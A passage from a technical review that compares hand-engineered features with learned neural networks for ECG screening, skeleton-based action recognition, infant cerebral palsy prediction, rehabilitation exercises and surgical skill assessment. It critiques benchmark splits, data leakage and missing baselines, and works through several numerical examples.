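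Over about ten months, doctors found atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk patients in the programme, compared with 3.6% of similar patients under usual care. Part of that difference must come from the extra monitoring itself. The trial was not randomised, and it did not compare the network with a simpler way of choosing whom to monitor, such as age or a score based on ECG features. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review of 19 studies, found no prospective trials showing fewer strokes or deaths.

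A smaller study in the Japanese city of Shimizu, *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, monitored 362 people for seven days and found 11 new cases of atrial fibrillation. The odds of having it were about five times as high for people the algorithm rated at moderate or high risk as for those it rated low, but the 95% interval for this ratio was 0.88 to 27.1.

Networks that predict future outcomes also lose more performance at new hospitals than networks that diagnose current conditions. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports that the AUROC of prognostic networks fell by 5% to 20% when researchers tested them on data from elsewhere. Specificity can fall sharply even when AUROC is good. For a network that predicts death, it dropped from 75.8% at the original medical centre to 32.8% in the UK Biobank, so false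 alarms at the same threshold would rise from about 24 to 67 per 100 survivors.

These tests did not include hand-engineered features, so it is unknown whether they would lose less. In activity recognition, Bento and colleagues found that hand-engineered features did lose less.

### Pretrained ECG networks

Researchers have also pretrained foundation models on large ECG collections. *SignalMC-MED* (2026) compares several foundation models with hand-engineered features on single-lead ECG and optical pulse recordings. The features usually beat MOMENT and Chronos-Bolt, two general time-series foundation models. Some models pretrained specifically on ECGs beat the features, but adding the features to those models' output still consistently improved the results. This differs from the result for Zvuloni and colleagues' hybrid, perhaps because a frozen pretrained network has not adapted to the task,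 so the features can add more.

Pretraining does not always beat training from scratch. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) compares eight ECG foundation models with networks trained from scratch. One of these networks, an S4 model, estimated body weight with an average error of 27.5 pounds, and only three of the eight foundation models did better. The foundation models' errors ranged from 26.4 pounds for ECG-CPC to 32.0 for HuBERT-ECG. For height, only ECG-CPC beat the S4 network.

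*BenchECG and xECG* (2025) gives results for PTB-XL, a public collection of 12-lead recordings. Four networks without pretraining reached AUROCs between 0.891 and 0.913. The pretrained foundation model ECG-JEPA reached 0.902 with a linear probe and 0.923 after fine-tuning, so it beat the best of the four only when fine-tuned, by 0.01.

The models can fail badly when the recording changes. Consumer devices usually record only lead I, the voltage difference between the two arms. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tests eight models with that lead alone. On PTB-XL, five of them had an AUROC between 0.509 and 0.540, close to chance. ECG-CPC, the most accurate at estimating weight and height from full recordings, scored 0.509. RELAY, the model presented in the paper for this kind of transfer, scored 0.763, and ECG-JEPA scored 0.728.

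On a Brazilian collection with the six abnormalities that Ribeiro and colleagues used, RELAY scored 0.955 and two other models scored above 0.94. Several of those abnormalities concern the heart's rate or rhythm, which any lead shows, so a program that measures RR intervals would lose little accuracy by switching to one lead. A baseline using hand-engineered features would therefore have been informative here, particularly for comparison with the five weak models.

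### Known measures, new signs and recording marks

A network that classifies ECGs as well as a model using hand-engineered features may have learned the same features. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2022) found that the features one network had learned resembled the criteria doctors use for diagnosis. Zvuloni and colleagues describe an experiment in which Beer and colleagues added a penalty during training to force a network to learn features unrelated to the hand-engineered ones. The network found new features, but they were poor at recognising atrial fibrillation. Where the signs of a condition are visible, experts seem to have already found most of the useful features.

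The same check is harder for conditions that experts cannot see. A doctor can confirm that a P wave is missing, but cannot tell whether a network has detected scarring or some mark of the clinic where the patient was treated. Networks can easily pick up such marks, as the brain-recording models did when they identified a recording's dataset almost perfectly.

*Mixed Signals* (2026) examines neural networks that detect heart attacks but relied on three recording artefacts: mains hum, the calibration pulse that some machines print and a low-pass filter. It tests whether large language models can diagnose these faults by examining the networks, without being told what is wrong. Opus and GLM identified all three artefacts, the recordings that contained them and the part of the network responsible, while DeepSeek missed the filter. None reported a fault in a control case where nothing was wrong.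 This makes hidden shortcuts easier to find, though the test covered only three artefacts.

Another experiment in *Mixed Signals* swapped the two arm electrodes, a common mistake that turns lead I upside down. The network's AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.766, and it classified 99% of the swapped normal recordings as abnormal. The language models then edited the network's weights to repair it. The best edit, by Opus, raised the AUROC on swapped recordings to 0.870 and cut the false alarm rate to 21%. A textbook check for swapped electrodes did better than this edit, with an AUROC of 0.882.

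Not every network depends on marks like these. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* tests for shortcuts by training a random forest to predict heart attacks from the machine's location, software version and cart number alone. Its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing. To check whether the network was only estimating age and sex, the researchers gave both to a logistic regression along with the network's prediction. Pretraining the network to estimate age still raised AUROC from 0.814 to 0.850 for one network design. The random forest test can only rule out shortcuts recorded in the metadata, so an artefact such as mains hum could have gone unnoticed.

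## Body movement from cameras and skeletons: large action collections and small clinical ones

Doctors know what to measure on an ECG, but there is no comparable list of measurements for telling a hug from a punch. Body movement datasets also range widely in size, from tens of thousands of labelled clips of everyday actions to a few dozen infants who later developed cerebral palsy.

### From video to joint positions

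Most of this research first reduces the video to a skeleton sequence, the positions of about 15 to 25 joints in every frame, and then classifies that sequence. A depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect measures the distance to each point in view, and its software estimates the joint positions in three dimensions. For ordinary video, a pose estimator (itself a trained network) finds the joints in each frame, often in only two dimensions. The second version of the Kinect tracks 25 joints, so three seconds at 30 frames a second give 90 × 25 × 3 = 6,750 coordinates.

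Engineers computed their features from these positions. Suppose a person's shoulder is at (0, 1.4, 0), the elbow at (0, 1.1, 0) and the wrist at (0.25, 1.1, 0), in metres sideways, up and towards the camera. The person then bends the arm, which moves the wrist to (0.15, 1.3, 0). Three common features describe this movement differently:

- **Relative position:** the wrist minus the elbow goes from (0.25, 0, 0) to (0.15, 0.2, 0). It doesn't depend on where the person stands, but it changes if the camera turns.
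- **Joint angle:** if a points from the elbow to the shoulder and b from the elbow to the wrist, then cos θ = a·b / (|a||b|). The angle falls from 90° to 37°, whatever the camera's direction or the length of the arm.
- **Lie-group description:** this records the rotation and shift that would carry one body part onto another. All such movements together form a Lie group, a smooth curved space, and an action traces a curve through it. Simple classifiers expect flat lists of numbers, so the engineer takes a logarithm, which turns each rotation into three numbers whose combined length is the angle in radians. For the upper arm and forearm, that length falls from 1.57 to 0.64.

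Each frame has its own values, so the engineer also has to summarise them over time, for example with a covariance matrix of the joint positions or with Fourier transforms of shorter and shorter stretches of the clip.

### How a graph convolution works

*Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018) introduced ST-GCN, a network that learns its own features from the joint positions. It treats the skeleton as a graph in which bones link the joints within a frame and each joint links to itself in the next frame.

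A layer first passes information along the bones. Every joint collects values from itself and from the joints one bone away. The network sorts them into three groups (the joint itself, neighbours nearer the centre of the body, and neighbours further out) and learns separate weights for each group. The new value at joint i is

f_out(i) = Σⱼ w(group of j) · f_in(j) / Z(group of j),

where j runs over joint i and its neighbours, and Z is the number of joints in j's group. Suppose each joint starts with only its height, and the weights are 1 for the outer group, −1 for the joint itself and 0 for the inner group. At the elbow, the result is the height of the wrist minus the height of the elbow, which goes from 0 to 0.2 as the arm bends. The layer has computed an engineer's relative position. If all three groups shared one weight, the elbow could only average the heights. That average rises by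 7 centimetres when the arm bends, and it would rise by the same amount if the person stood on tiptoe.

The layer then applies an ordinary convolution over nine frames at each joint. A filter that subtracts earlier values from later ones would show that the wrist is rising. ST-GCN stacks nine such layers, and each one carries information one bone further. The wrist is eight bones from the ankle, so the later layers can respond to an arm and a leg moving together. Finally, the network averages over all joints and frames and uses the resulting 256 numbers to classify the action.

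Engineers still drew the graph and defined the groups. Yan and colleagues tested how much these choices mattered on Kinetics, a collection of about 300,000 YouTube clips showing 400 kinds of action. A network that convolved over time but ignored the bones recognised 20.3% of the clips. A graph network with a single group did no better, at 19.3%. Using three groups raised accuracy to 29.9%, and adding a learned importance for each bone raised it to 30.7%. A method built on hand-engineered features reached 14.9%.

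A skeleton also leaves out objects and scenery, which many of these actions depend on. A network that used the video frames scored 57.0% on Kinetics. But on 30 classes defined mainly by body movement, ST-GCN scored 72.4% and a video network scored 70.4%.

### The NTU benchmark

*NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the dataset that most skeleton research has used since. It has 56,880 clips of 40 people performing 60 actions, such as drinking, falling over and hugging. Three Kinect cameras filmed each performance at the same time from different angles.

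The dataset has two standard tests. The new-person test is a grouped split that uses 20 people for training and the other 20 for testing. The new-camera test uses clips from two cameras for training and clips from the third for testing. Every performance in its test set therefore appears in the training set from other angles, so it measures only how well a classifier handles a new viewpoint. Scores are usually higher on this test than on the new-person test.

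Shahroudy and colleagues tested six hand-engineered methods, three on depth images and three on skeletons. The best depth method scored 32.2% on new people but 22.3% on the new camera, and another fell from 30.6% to 7.3%. The skeleton methods scored higher on the new camera than on new people. The engineers' choice to reduce the image to joints protected these methods against the change of camera.

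The first recurrent networks were barely better than the best hand-engineered features. On people not seen in training, an LSTM was half a percentage point more accurate, and a version with a separate memory for each part of the body was 2.7 points more accurate. Two years later, ST-GCN increased the lead to 21 points.

Many later systems also train separate models on joint positions, on bones and on the frame-to-frame motion of each, then combine the predictions. *NeuroPath* (2026) describes this practice as common. A bone is the position of one joint relative to another, so part of the input is still hand-engineered. *TSkel-Mamba* (2025) models time with a state space model, the kind of network that did best on the MONSTER archive.

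The highest scores come from two 2026 studies that changed how the skeleton enters the network. *E2E-GNet* (Olaoluwa and Drira, 2026) removes each skeleton's position and size, learns how to transform it, and flattens the resulting curved space with a logarithm, much as the Lie-group method does. It then learns a scaling that reduces the distortion from flattening. Even without the learned transformation and scaling, its small network of convolutions and an LSTM scored 93.2% on people it wasn't trained on, about the same as the best graph networks.

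Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif (2026), in *Skarimva*, improved the data instead of the model. They combined all three cameras to calculate better joint positions, because the original skeletons contain errors where one body part hides another. With the new skeletons, the accuracy of an existing graph network, ProtoGCN, rose from 93.8% to 97.5%, which cut its errors by more than half.

| Method | Features | New people | New camera |
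|---|---|---|---|
| Skeletal quads (2014) | Engineered | 38.6 | 41.4 |
| Lie group (2014) | Engineered | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| Dynamic skeletons (2015) | Engineered | 60.2 | 65.2 |
| LSTM (2016) | Learned | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| LSTM with body parts (2016) | Learned | 62.9 | 70.3 |
| ST-GCN (2018) | Learned | 81.5 | 88.3 |
| TSkel-Mamba (2025) | Learned | 93.2 | 97.4 |
| ProtoGCN (2025) | Learned | 93.8 | 97.8 |
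| E2E-GNet (2026) | Learned | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| ProtoGCN, three-camera skeletons (2026) | Learned | 97.5 | – |

### Why the lead is so large

The 40,320 training clips in the new-person test are part of the answer, but the 2016 networks had the same clips and hardly beat the hand-engineered features. Much of the later gain came from better network designs and, most recently, better skeletons. The Kinetics experiment suggests why ST-GCN helped. ST-GCN applies the same weights at every joint, so one clip gives many examples of how neighbouring joints move together, while the groups keep the directions along the body distinct. Skeletons also have the shared structure that Middlehurst and colleagues thought mixed time series lack, because the same joints connect in the same way in every clip.

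The comparison also favors the networks because the hand-engineered methods in the table date from 2014 and 2015, while researchers have kept improving the networks for a decade. Shahroudy and colleagues also paired the engineered features with linear classifiers to cope with the size of the dataset, and on other large datasets a linear classifier seemed to limit the accuracy of fixed features. LieNet, a network that learned transformations of the Lie-group description, reached 61.4% on new people in 2017, 11 points more than the original method but still 20 points below ST-GCN. A better classifier would therefore probably have closed only part of the gap.

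With pretraining, learned features can beat hand-engineered ones even when few clips are labelled. Do, Chen and Kim (2026), in *One for All*, pretrained a foundation model, SOfA, on eight skeleton datasets without labels. SOfA identifies each joint by name, such as "left wrist", because sensors number joints differently. With labels for only 1% of the NTU training clips, about seven per action, it scored 71.6% on new people. The best hand-engineered features scored 60.2% with all the labels. However, SOfA's pretraining data included unlabelled NTU clips.

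On Florence, a small dataset from a sensor that tracks 15 joints, the lead shrinks to 0.8 percentage points. A linear probe on SOfA scored 91.7%, and the Lie-group method from 2014 scored 90.9%. Two earlier pretrained networks, which do not adapt to different sensors, scored 66.8% and 73.7%.

Tracking more points on the body can also lower accuracy, even with 40,000 clips. In a single-model test by Bermuth and colleagues, ProtoGCN's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 94.3% when it used 137 points, including the face and all the fingers, instead of the usual 25 joints.

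### Infant movements and cerebral palsy

Cerebral palsy is a lasting movement disability caused by injury to the developing brain. Doctors usually diagnose it between 12 and 24 months of age, but treatment may help more if it starts earlier. In the general movement assessment, trained observers watch a video of a baby lying awake on its back about three months after the due date. Healthy babies at that age make small "fidgety" movements all over the body, and the absence of these movements is a warning sign. Few clinicians have the training, so researchers have tried to automate the assessment.

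*Machine Learning of Infant Spontaneous Movements* (Ihlen, Støen and colleagues, 2019) applied hand-engineered features to videos of 377 high-risk infants from Norway and the United States, 41 of whom later had cerebral palsy. Software tracked the arms, legs, head and torso and computed 990 features for each five-second period, describing how fast and how far each part moved and how the parts moved together. A statistical procedure selected the useful features and condensed them into five scores, and a linear classifier labelled each period. An infant counted as positive if the classifier flagged more than half of the periods.

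In cross-validation, the model flagged 38 of the 41 infants with cerebral palsy (92.7% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 81.6% of the unaffected infants (its specificity). Ihlen and colleagues could not say how the selected features differ between the two groups and could only speculate that the movements of affected infants vary less. Hand-engineered features are easy to explain one at a time, but that advantage largely disappears when a model condenses 990 of them into five scores.

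*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) then compared a deep network with this approach and with expert observers. The study included 557 high-risk infants from 13 hospitals in Norway, Belgium, India and the United States, 84 of whom had cerebral palsy. A tracker located 19 body points in each frame. An automatic search chose ten network designs, and the team trained each on seven different splits of the 418 development infants. The prediction for each five-second window was the median of the 70 networks' outputs, and the prediction for each infant was the median over all windows.

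The team also retrained the earlier feature-based model on the same tracked points. To compare the methods fairly, they set both models' sensitivity in advance to match the experts', about 70%. The results are for 139 other infants, 21 of whom had cerebral palsy. The experts' figures exclude four infants whose exaggerated movements the assessment does not cover.

| Method | Affected infants found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
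|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 15 of 21 | 7 of 118 | 71.4% | 94.1% |
| Hand-engineered features | 15 of 21 | 32 of 118 | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| Expert observers | 14 of 20 | 13 of 115 | 70.0% | 88.7% |

The networks found the same number of affected infants as the feature model and raised fewer than a quarter as many false alarms. Their accuracy differed significantly from the feature model's (p < 0.001) but not from the experts' (p = 0.11). The sensitivities are also uncertain because there were only 21 affected infants, and the 95% interval for the networks runs from 48% to 89%.

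The result is surprising because only 63 infants with cerebral palsy were available for training, and fixed features should do well with so few examples. The feature model may have suffered from the change of tracker, since Ihlen and colleagues designed its features for six body parts and Groos and colleagues applied it to 19 points. The share of affected infants it identified fell from 93% to 71%, and the share of unaffected infants it correctly cleared fell from 82% to 73%. Some of the drop could also be due to the different infants or to optimism in the original cross-validation. The network system also averaged 70 models, which reduces variance. The comparison therefore shows that this network system beat this feature model, but it is weaker evidence about how well carefully redesigned features would do.

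Groos and colleagues chose their 139 test infants at random within each original study, country and type of cerebral palsy, so the infants were new but came from the same hospitals as the training data. They call this external validation, but performance could be lower at a hospital that contributed no training videos, as it was for several ECG networks. Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) have since published an open system for the same task in *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis after seeing the results.

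### Rehabilitation exercises

Clinicians could also use skeleton data to check whether patients do their exercises correctly at home. Olaoluwa and Drira tested E2E-GNet on three small exercise datasets. EHE has 25 elderly people doing morning exercises, ten of whom have Alzheimer's disease. KIMORE has 78 people, 34 of them with back pain, Parkinson's disease or other conditions that affect movement. In UI-PRMD, ten healthy people do each exercise correctly and then deliberately do it incorrectly. The table shows accuracy, using five-fold grouped splits for all results.

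| Dataset | Exercise sequences | E2E-GNet without its two new layers | Best earlier network | E2E-GNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHE | 869 | 81.7% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| KIMORE | 1,769 | 74.7% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| UI-PRMD | 1,326 | 81.4% | 92.4% | 95.2% |

E2E-GNet has about 70,000 weights here, while one competitor has 267 million, so a small network is enough for these datasets. But it leads by 0.8 points on EHE, and the accuracy of its own variants there ranged from 85.2% to 87.1%. On UI-PRMD, each test fold has about two people.

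All six competitors are neural networks. Olaoluwa and Drira say that deep learning has replaced the hand-engineered features of earlier studies, but their comparison includes no classifier that uses them. Such a classifier would be a natural baseline, because a physiotherapist can often say what makes a repetition wrong, such as a knee that doesn't bend far enough. A knee angle measures that directly and also shows the patient what to change. Either approach would probably score higher on UI-PRMD than on data from patients, since UI-PRMD records healthy people imitating mistakes, and they may move differently from patients who can't avoid them.

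### Posture and motion

In *Classifying Daily Activities Needs Posture, Reconstructing Them Needs Motion*, Farahmandi and Blohm (2026) asked which information in a skeleton sequence identifies an activity. They cut 1,385 single movement cycles from videos of 77 people doing 16 activities, including walking, crawling, kicking and sitting cross-legged. A pose estimator located 16 joints in three dimensions, which gave 48 time series per cycle.

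They compared three ways of describing a cycle by training a random forest on each. The first fits polynomials to every series: a constant for the joint's average position, then terms that add a steady trend and a curve. The second, temporal movement primitives, describes each series as a weighted sum of five smooth curves that all the series share. The third is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the cycle to 32 numbers and tries to rebuild it from them.

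The 48 average joint positions alone reached 96.7% accuracy. Trends and curves added nothing, and the movement primitives, with 240 numbers, reached 96.8%. The autoencoder reached 89.3%. Nine joints (the wrists, elbows, knees, ankles and neck) were enough for 96%, while the other seven reached 80%. When Farahmandi and Blohm subtracted each joint's average position, accuracy fell well below that of the averages alone, however many polynomial terms they added. With only the constant term, accuracy was still 45%, which is puzzling because a series should average zero once its average has been subtracted.

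Rebuilding the movement gave the opposite result. Average positions produce a body that doesn't move, so they captured none of the variation over time. The movement primitives captured between 15% and 95% of it, depending on the activity, and animations made from them looked like the real movements.

The study is weak evidence against learned features in general. Its autoencoder averages over time before compressing and then outputs the same pose for every frame, so it cannot represent movement. Farahmandi and Blohm chose it as a minimal baseline. They also don't mention keeping each person's data in a single split. This probably matters less than usual because there is only about one cycle per person and activity, so the training data rarely contain the test person doing the same activity.

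The strong result for posture also depends on which activities are being classified. Crawling and sitting cross-legged look different in a single frame, but picking up a box and putting it down involve much the same poses in a different order, so average positions could hardly separate them. For a short list of distinct activities, any network should have to beat a baseline of average joint positions, which took 0.37 seconds to compute for the whole dataset, compared with 87 minutes to train the autoencoder.

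Clinical questions are more often about how someone moves. Farahmandi and Blohm expect posture to be less useful for recognising a limp or the reduced arm swing of Parkinson's disease. The infants in the cerebral palsy studies all lie on their backs, and surgeons of different skill may hold an instrument in much the same way, so simple features for these problems need to measure timing, speed or coordination.

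## Surgical skill: scores, explanations and motion metrics

One surgeon may drive a needle through tissue in a single arc, while another who holds it the same way stops, backs out and tries again. Training hospitals usually judge such differences by asking a senior surgeon to watch and fill in a rating form. On a common form, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), the senior surgeon scores points such as respect for tissue and needle handling from 1 to 5. Rating takes a lot of experts' time and the results vary with the rater, so researchers have trained classifiers to grade skill from video or recorded instrument motion. Trainees also need to know what to change, so explanation matters more here than in most of the earlier cases.

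### Measuring a movement

Robots such as the da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console, record the position of each instrument many times a second. Wang and Majewicz Fey (2018), in *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Network for Objective Skill Evaluation*, list time, path length, jerk and curvature among the hand-engineered features that researchers often compute from these positions. If p(n) is the position of the instrument tip at sample n and Δt is the time between samples, four common measures are:

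- **Time** T: how long the movement takes.
- **Path length:** L = Σ |p(n+1) − p(n)|, the distance the tip travels.
- **Economy of motion:** the straight-line distance from start to end divided by L, so a perfectly direct movement scores 1. (Some researchers use the name for the path length itself.)
- **Jerk** j: how fast the acceleration changes. Smooth movements have little of it. To compare movements of different length and duration, engineers can use the scaled total (T⁵ / L²) · Σ |j(n)|² Δt, which has no units.

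Suppose an expert moves the tip 50 mm in a straight line in two seconds, as smoothly as possible. A trainee takes a detour, moving 25 mm, stopping, and then moving another 40 mm, with each part taking two seconds. The trainee's path is 65 mm, 30% longer than the expert's, so the trainee's economy of motion is 50/65 = 0.77.

For a movement that starts and ends at rest, the smallest possible value of Σ |j|² Δt is 720 × distance² / time⁵. This is 56,250 mm²/s⁵ for the expert and about 50,100 for the trainee's two parts together. The trainee looks slightly smoother by this total, despite the stop, because slow movements have little jerk. The scaled version corrects for this and is 720 for the expert and about 12,100 for the trainee.

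Jerk is also sensitive to measurement error, because computing it from positions requires taking differences three times. At 30 samples a second, an error of 0.1 mm in one position can change the computed jerk by 8,100 mm/s³, while the expert's true jerk never exceeds 375 mm/s³. Engineers therefore smooth the positions first, and the amount of smoothing affects the result.

Most operations don't use a robot, so instrument positions have to come from video. *Tool Detection and Operative Skill Assessment in Surgical Videos* (2018) used a neural network to find the instruments in recordings of gallbladder removal, then computed engineered measures from their tracks. The paper describes the results as consistent with surgeons' ratings, and the video with the greatest economy of motion did receive 18.67 out of 20. But the raters gave only 9.33 to another video in which the paper describes the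 surgeon as handling the grasper adeptly.

### Eight surgeons and a robot

Most research on automatic grading uses JIGSAWS, a public dataset of surgeons practising on a bench-top model with a da Vinci robot. Eight surgeons did three tasks (suturing, needle passing and knot tying) up to five times each. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026) reports 39 trials of suturing, 28 of needle passing and 36 of knot tying. The robot recorded 76 channels, 30 times a second, for the two handles the surgeon holds and the two instruments that follow them.

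Each trial has two skill labels, the surgeon's self-reported experience and a total score from 6 to 30 that an experienced surgeon gave the trial on a modified OSATS form. According to *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017), four of the surgeons had less than 10 hours on surgical robots, two had between 10 and 100, and two had more than 100.

Wang and Majewicz Fey trained a convolutional network on two-second windows of the motion data. With labels based on the ratings, it classified 92.5% of the windows correctly in suturing, 95.4% in needle passing and 91.3% in knot tying. With labels based on self-reported experience, it classified 93.4%, 89.8% and 84.9% correctly.

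Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating surgical skills from kinematic data using convolutional neural networks*, gave a small network the whole trial instead. Its first layer has separate filters for related channels, such as the three velocities of one instrument, so the design uses expert knowledge even though the features are learned. Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019), in *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, used only the video. The table gives accuracy, in percent, at predicting self-reported experience.

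| Method | Features | Suturing | Needle passing | Knot tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy features and nearest neighbour | Engineered | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Counts of short motion "words" | Engineered | 89.7 | 96.3 | 61.1 |
| Network on two-second windows of motion | Learned | 93.4 | 89.8 | 84.9 |
| Network on whole trials of motion | Learned | 100 | 100 | 92.1 |
| Pretrained network on video (optical flow) | Learned | 100 | 100 | 95.1 |

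The entropy features do at least as well as every network. They measure how unpredictable a signal is by finding similar stretches of motion and checking how often they are still similar one sample later. The comparison with Wang and Majewicz Fey's network is a little unfair, because that network uses two seconds of a trial and the entropy features need the whole trial.

The video network depended heavily on pretraining. Funke and colleagues started from weights trained on Kinetics, the collection of YouTube clips used in skeleton research. When they trained the same network from scratch, its accuracy on knot tying fell from 95.1% to 41.0%, below the 44% it would have scored by always answering "novice".

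### Known and unknown surgeons

All these results come from the same test, which leaves out one trial from each surgeon and trains on the rest, so every surgeon in the test set is also in the training set. Self-reported experience doesn't change from trial to trial, so a classifier that only recognised the eight surgeons would score 100%. Saeb and colleagues illustrated this problem with walking speed.

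The ratings suggest that something like this happened. In *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data* (2019), Ismail Fawaz's team also trained their network to predict the ratings, and measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For suturing, the correlation was 0.60 for the network and 0.59 for the entropy features. Both methods had sorted the same trials into experience groups without a mistake, yet neither closely matched the rating surgeon's order. Noise in one person's ratings would also lower the correlation, so this evidence is only suggestive. Experience is also a questionable label for skill, since the experts averaged 17.7 points on knot tying and the intermediates 17.1.

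The obvious remedy is to test on a surgeon whose trials were all left out of training. Funke and colleagues argue that JIGSAWS is too small for this, because holding out one expert leaves only one to train on. When they tried it on knot tying, their network recognised most novices but struggled with intermediates and experts.

In *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the suturing trials with seven networks. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over the six rating items.

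| Network | Input | New trial, known surgeon | New surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Video | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| Convolutional with LSTM | Video | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Transformer | Video | 0.821 | 0.635 |
| LSTM | Motion | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Transformer | Motion | 0.560 | −0.013 |
| Two LSTMs | Both | 0.857 | 0.671 |
| Two transformers | Both | 0.808 | 0.654 |

The network that did best on known surgeons came second to last on new ones, where the motion-only transformer's predictions no longer correlated with the ratings. In Hu and colleagues' own averages, the video network with an LSTM beat both combined networks in both tests, which contradicts their conclusion that combining motion and video consistently beats either alone. With eight surgeons, one unusual person can change the models' ranking, so I wouldn't read much into that network's lead.

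They also report that deep networks outperformed earlier published results for hand-engineered features in both tests. If so, hand-engineered features did not have the advantage on new people that Bento and colleagues found in activity recognition. This comparison with other papers is weak evidence, though, because the study did not retrain a feature-based classifier on its own folds.

None of these studies tested a model on a task that was missing from its training data. The three earlier teams trained a separate network for each task, and Hu and colleagues used only suturing. Simple motion measures would not transfer unchanged either, since a good path length differs between a stitch and a knot, but an engineer would know to measure experts again on the new task.

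### Ninety-nine cataract operations

JIGSAWS was recorded on bench-top models, which don't bleed, move or vary much, so results on it are weak evidence about real operations. *Video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* (Hira, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used 99 videos of capsulorhexis, the step of cataract surgery in which the surgeon tears a round opening in the membrane around the lens. One expert surgeon rated each video on two items, and these ratings determined whether the video was labelled expert or novice.

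The engineered methods first find points where the image changes sharply in both space and time. They describe the patch around each point by the directions of its edges and motion, and cluster the descriptions into a vocabulary of visual "words". Hira and colleagues then summarised the words in five ways: counts, counts of word sequences together with their timing, frequencies over time, texture patterns and entropy. They gave each summary to several standard classifiers.

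They compared these with three networks. One detects the instrument tips and passes their velocities to a convolutional network. The other two process whole video frames with an LSTM, and one of them adds attention, which weights regions of the image and moments in the video.

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Texture summary, worst engineered result | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.60) |
| Best engineered result | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.85) |
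| Whole frames, no attention | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.85) |
| Whole frames with attention | 0.78 (0.69 to 0.88) |
| Detected instrument tips | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) |

Hira and colleagues conclude that deep learning is necessary for this kind of assessment, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim. The texture summary was at chance with every classifier (0.49 to 0.54), and the other engineered methods had uneven sensitivity and specificity. Still, the best of them was level with the networks, though it was the best of many combinations. The engineered summaries were also general-purpose descriptions of video. The study includes no classifier that uses time and path length, which take a few lines of code to compute once a network has found the instrument tips. Such a classifier would have been a useful baseline, because *RICA2* (2024) found on another public set of cataract videos that the length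 of the operation predicts the surgeon's skill well.

Accurate tip positions appear to matter more than the choice of network. In an earlier study of the same 99 videos, people marked the tips by hand, and a network trained on the tips' velocities reached an AUROC of 0.86. The review *Deep learning-driven approach for cataract management* gives the tip-velocity network's accuracy as 84.8%, compared with 63.4% for a network using the motion of the whole image. It also reports that combining the two did not help.

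The attention network's AUROC was eight points lower than with hand-marked tips, but Hira and colleagues prefer it because its sensitivity was 0.843 and its specificity 0.75, against 0.824 and 0.71 with hand-marked tips. This advantage holds only at the chosen threshold, and on this dataset it amounts to one more expert video and two more novice videos classified correctly.

All these scores are probably too high. Hira and colleagues report in their preprint that they assigned videos to folds at random and that the videos carried no information identifying the surgeon. The same surgeon could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and they acknowledge in the published version that this may have inflated the results.

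### The same operation a few years later

In *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024) tested such networks on 51 videos that the same institution recorded a few years later with the same equipment and rating method. Residents (surgeons in training) performed all the operations. The videos averaged almost six minutes, compared with about two and a half in the original set, and only five were labeled expert.

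The team also tried to guide the attention by penalising the network during training when its attention fell away from the hand-marked instrument tips. The tips need to be marked only in the training videos.

| Network | AUROC, original videos | AUROC, later videos (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention as in Hira and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.37 (0.06 to 0.68) |
| No attention | 0.87 | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.83) |
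| Guided attention, weighted average of regions | 0.88 | 0.60 (0.34 to 0.87) |
| Guided attention, single best region | 0.77 | 0.67 (0.51 to 0.82) |

On the later videos, the original attention network recognised only 4 of the 46 novice performances. Guiding the attention seems to have helped, and the network that kept the least of the image had the smallest drop in performance when the videos changed. But with only five expert videos the intervals are very wide, and the last row is one of the best results among 14 networks, so its true AUROC could be close to chance. The test again included no hand-engineered features. Duration would have been an interesting one to include, since a cut-off chosen on the earlier, shorter videos would probably have labelled almost all the later ones as novice, and 46 of those 51 were.

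### Which moments decided the score

A grade alone doesn't help a trainee improve. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues therefore designed their network so that it could also show which moments of a trial led to the grade, using a class activation map. Its last convolutional layer produces 32 series, one per filter, each as long as the trial. The network averages each series over time and computes the score for every class as a weighted sum of the averages. Leaving out the constant from the averaging, the score for class c is

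z_c = Σₖ wₖᶜ Σₜ Aₖ(t),

where Aₖ(t) is the output of filter k at time t and wₖᶜ is the weight that connects it to class c. Swapping the order of the sums gives the same score as a total over time, and the term for each moment is the class activation map:

M_c(t) = Σₖ wₖᶜ Aₖ(t).

In a network with two filters and four time steps, the first filter might output 0, 3, 1, 0 and the second 2, 0, 0, 1, with weights for "novice" of 1 and −0.5. Adding the weighted outputs at each time step gives the map −1, 3, 1, −0.5, which sums to the novice score of 2.5. The second time step raised the score the most.

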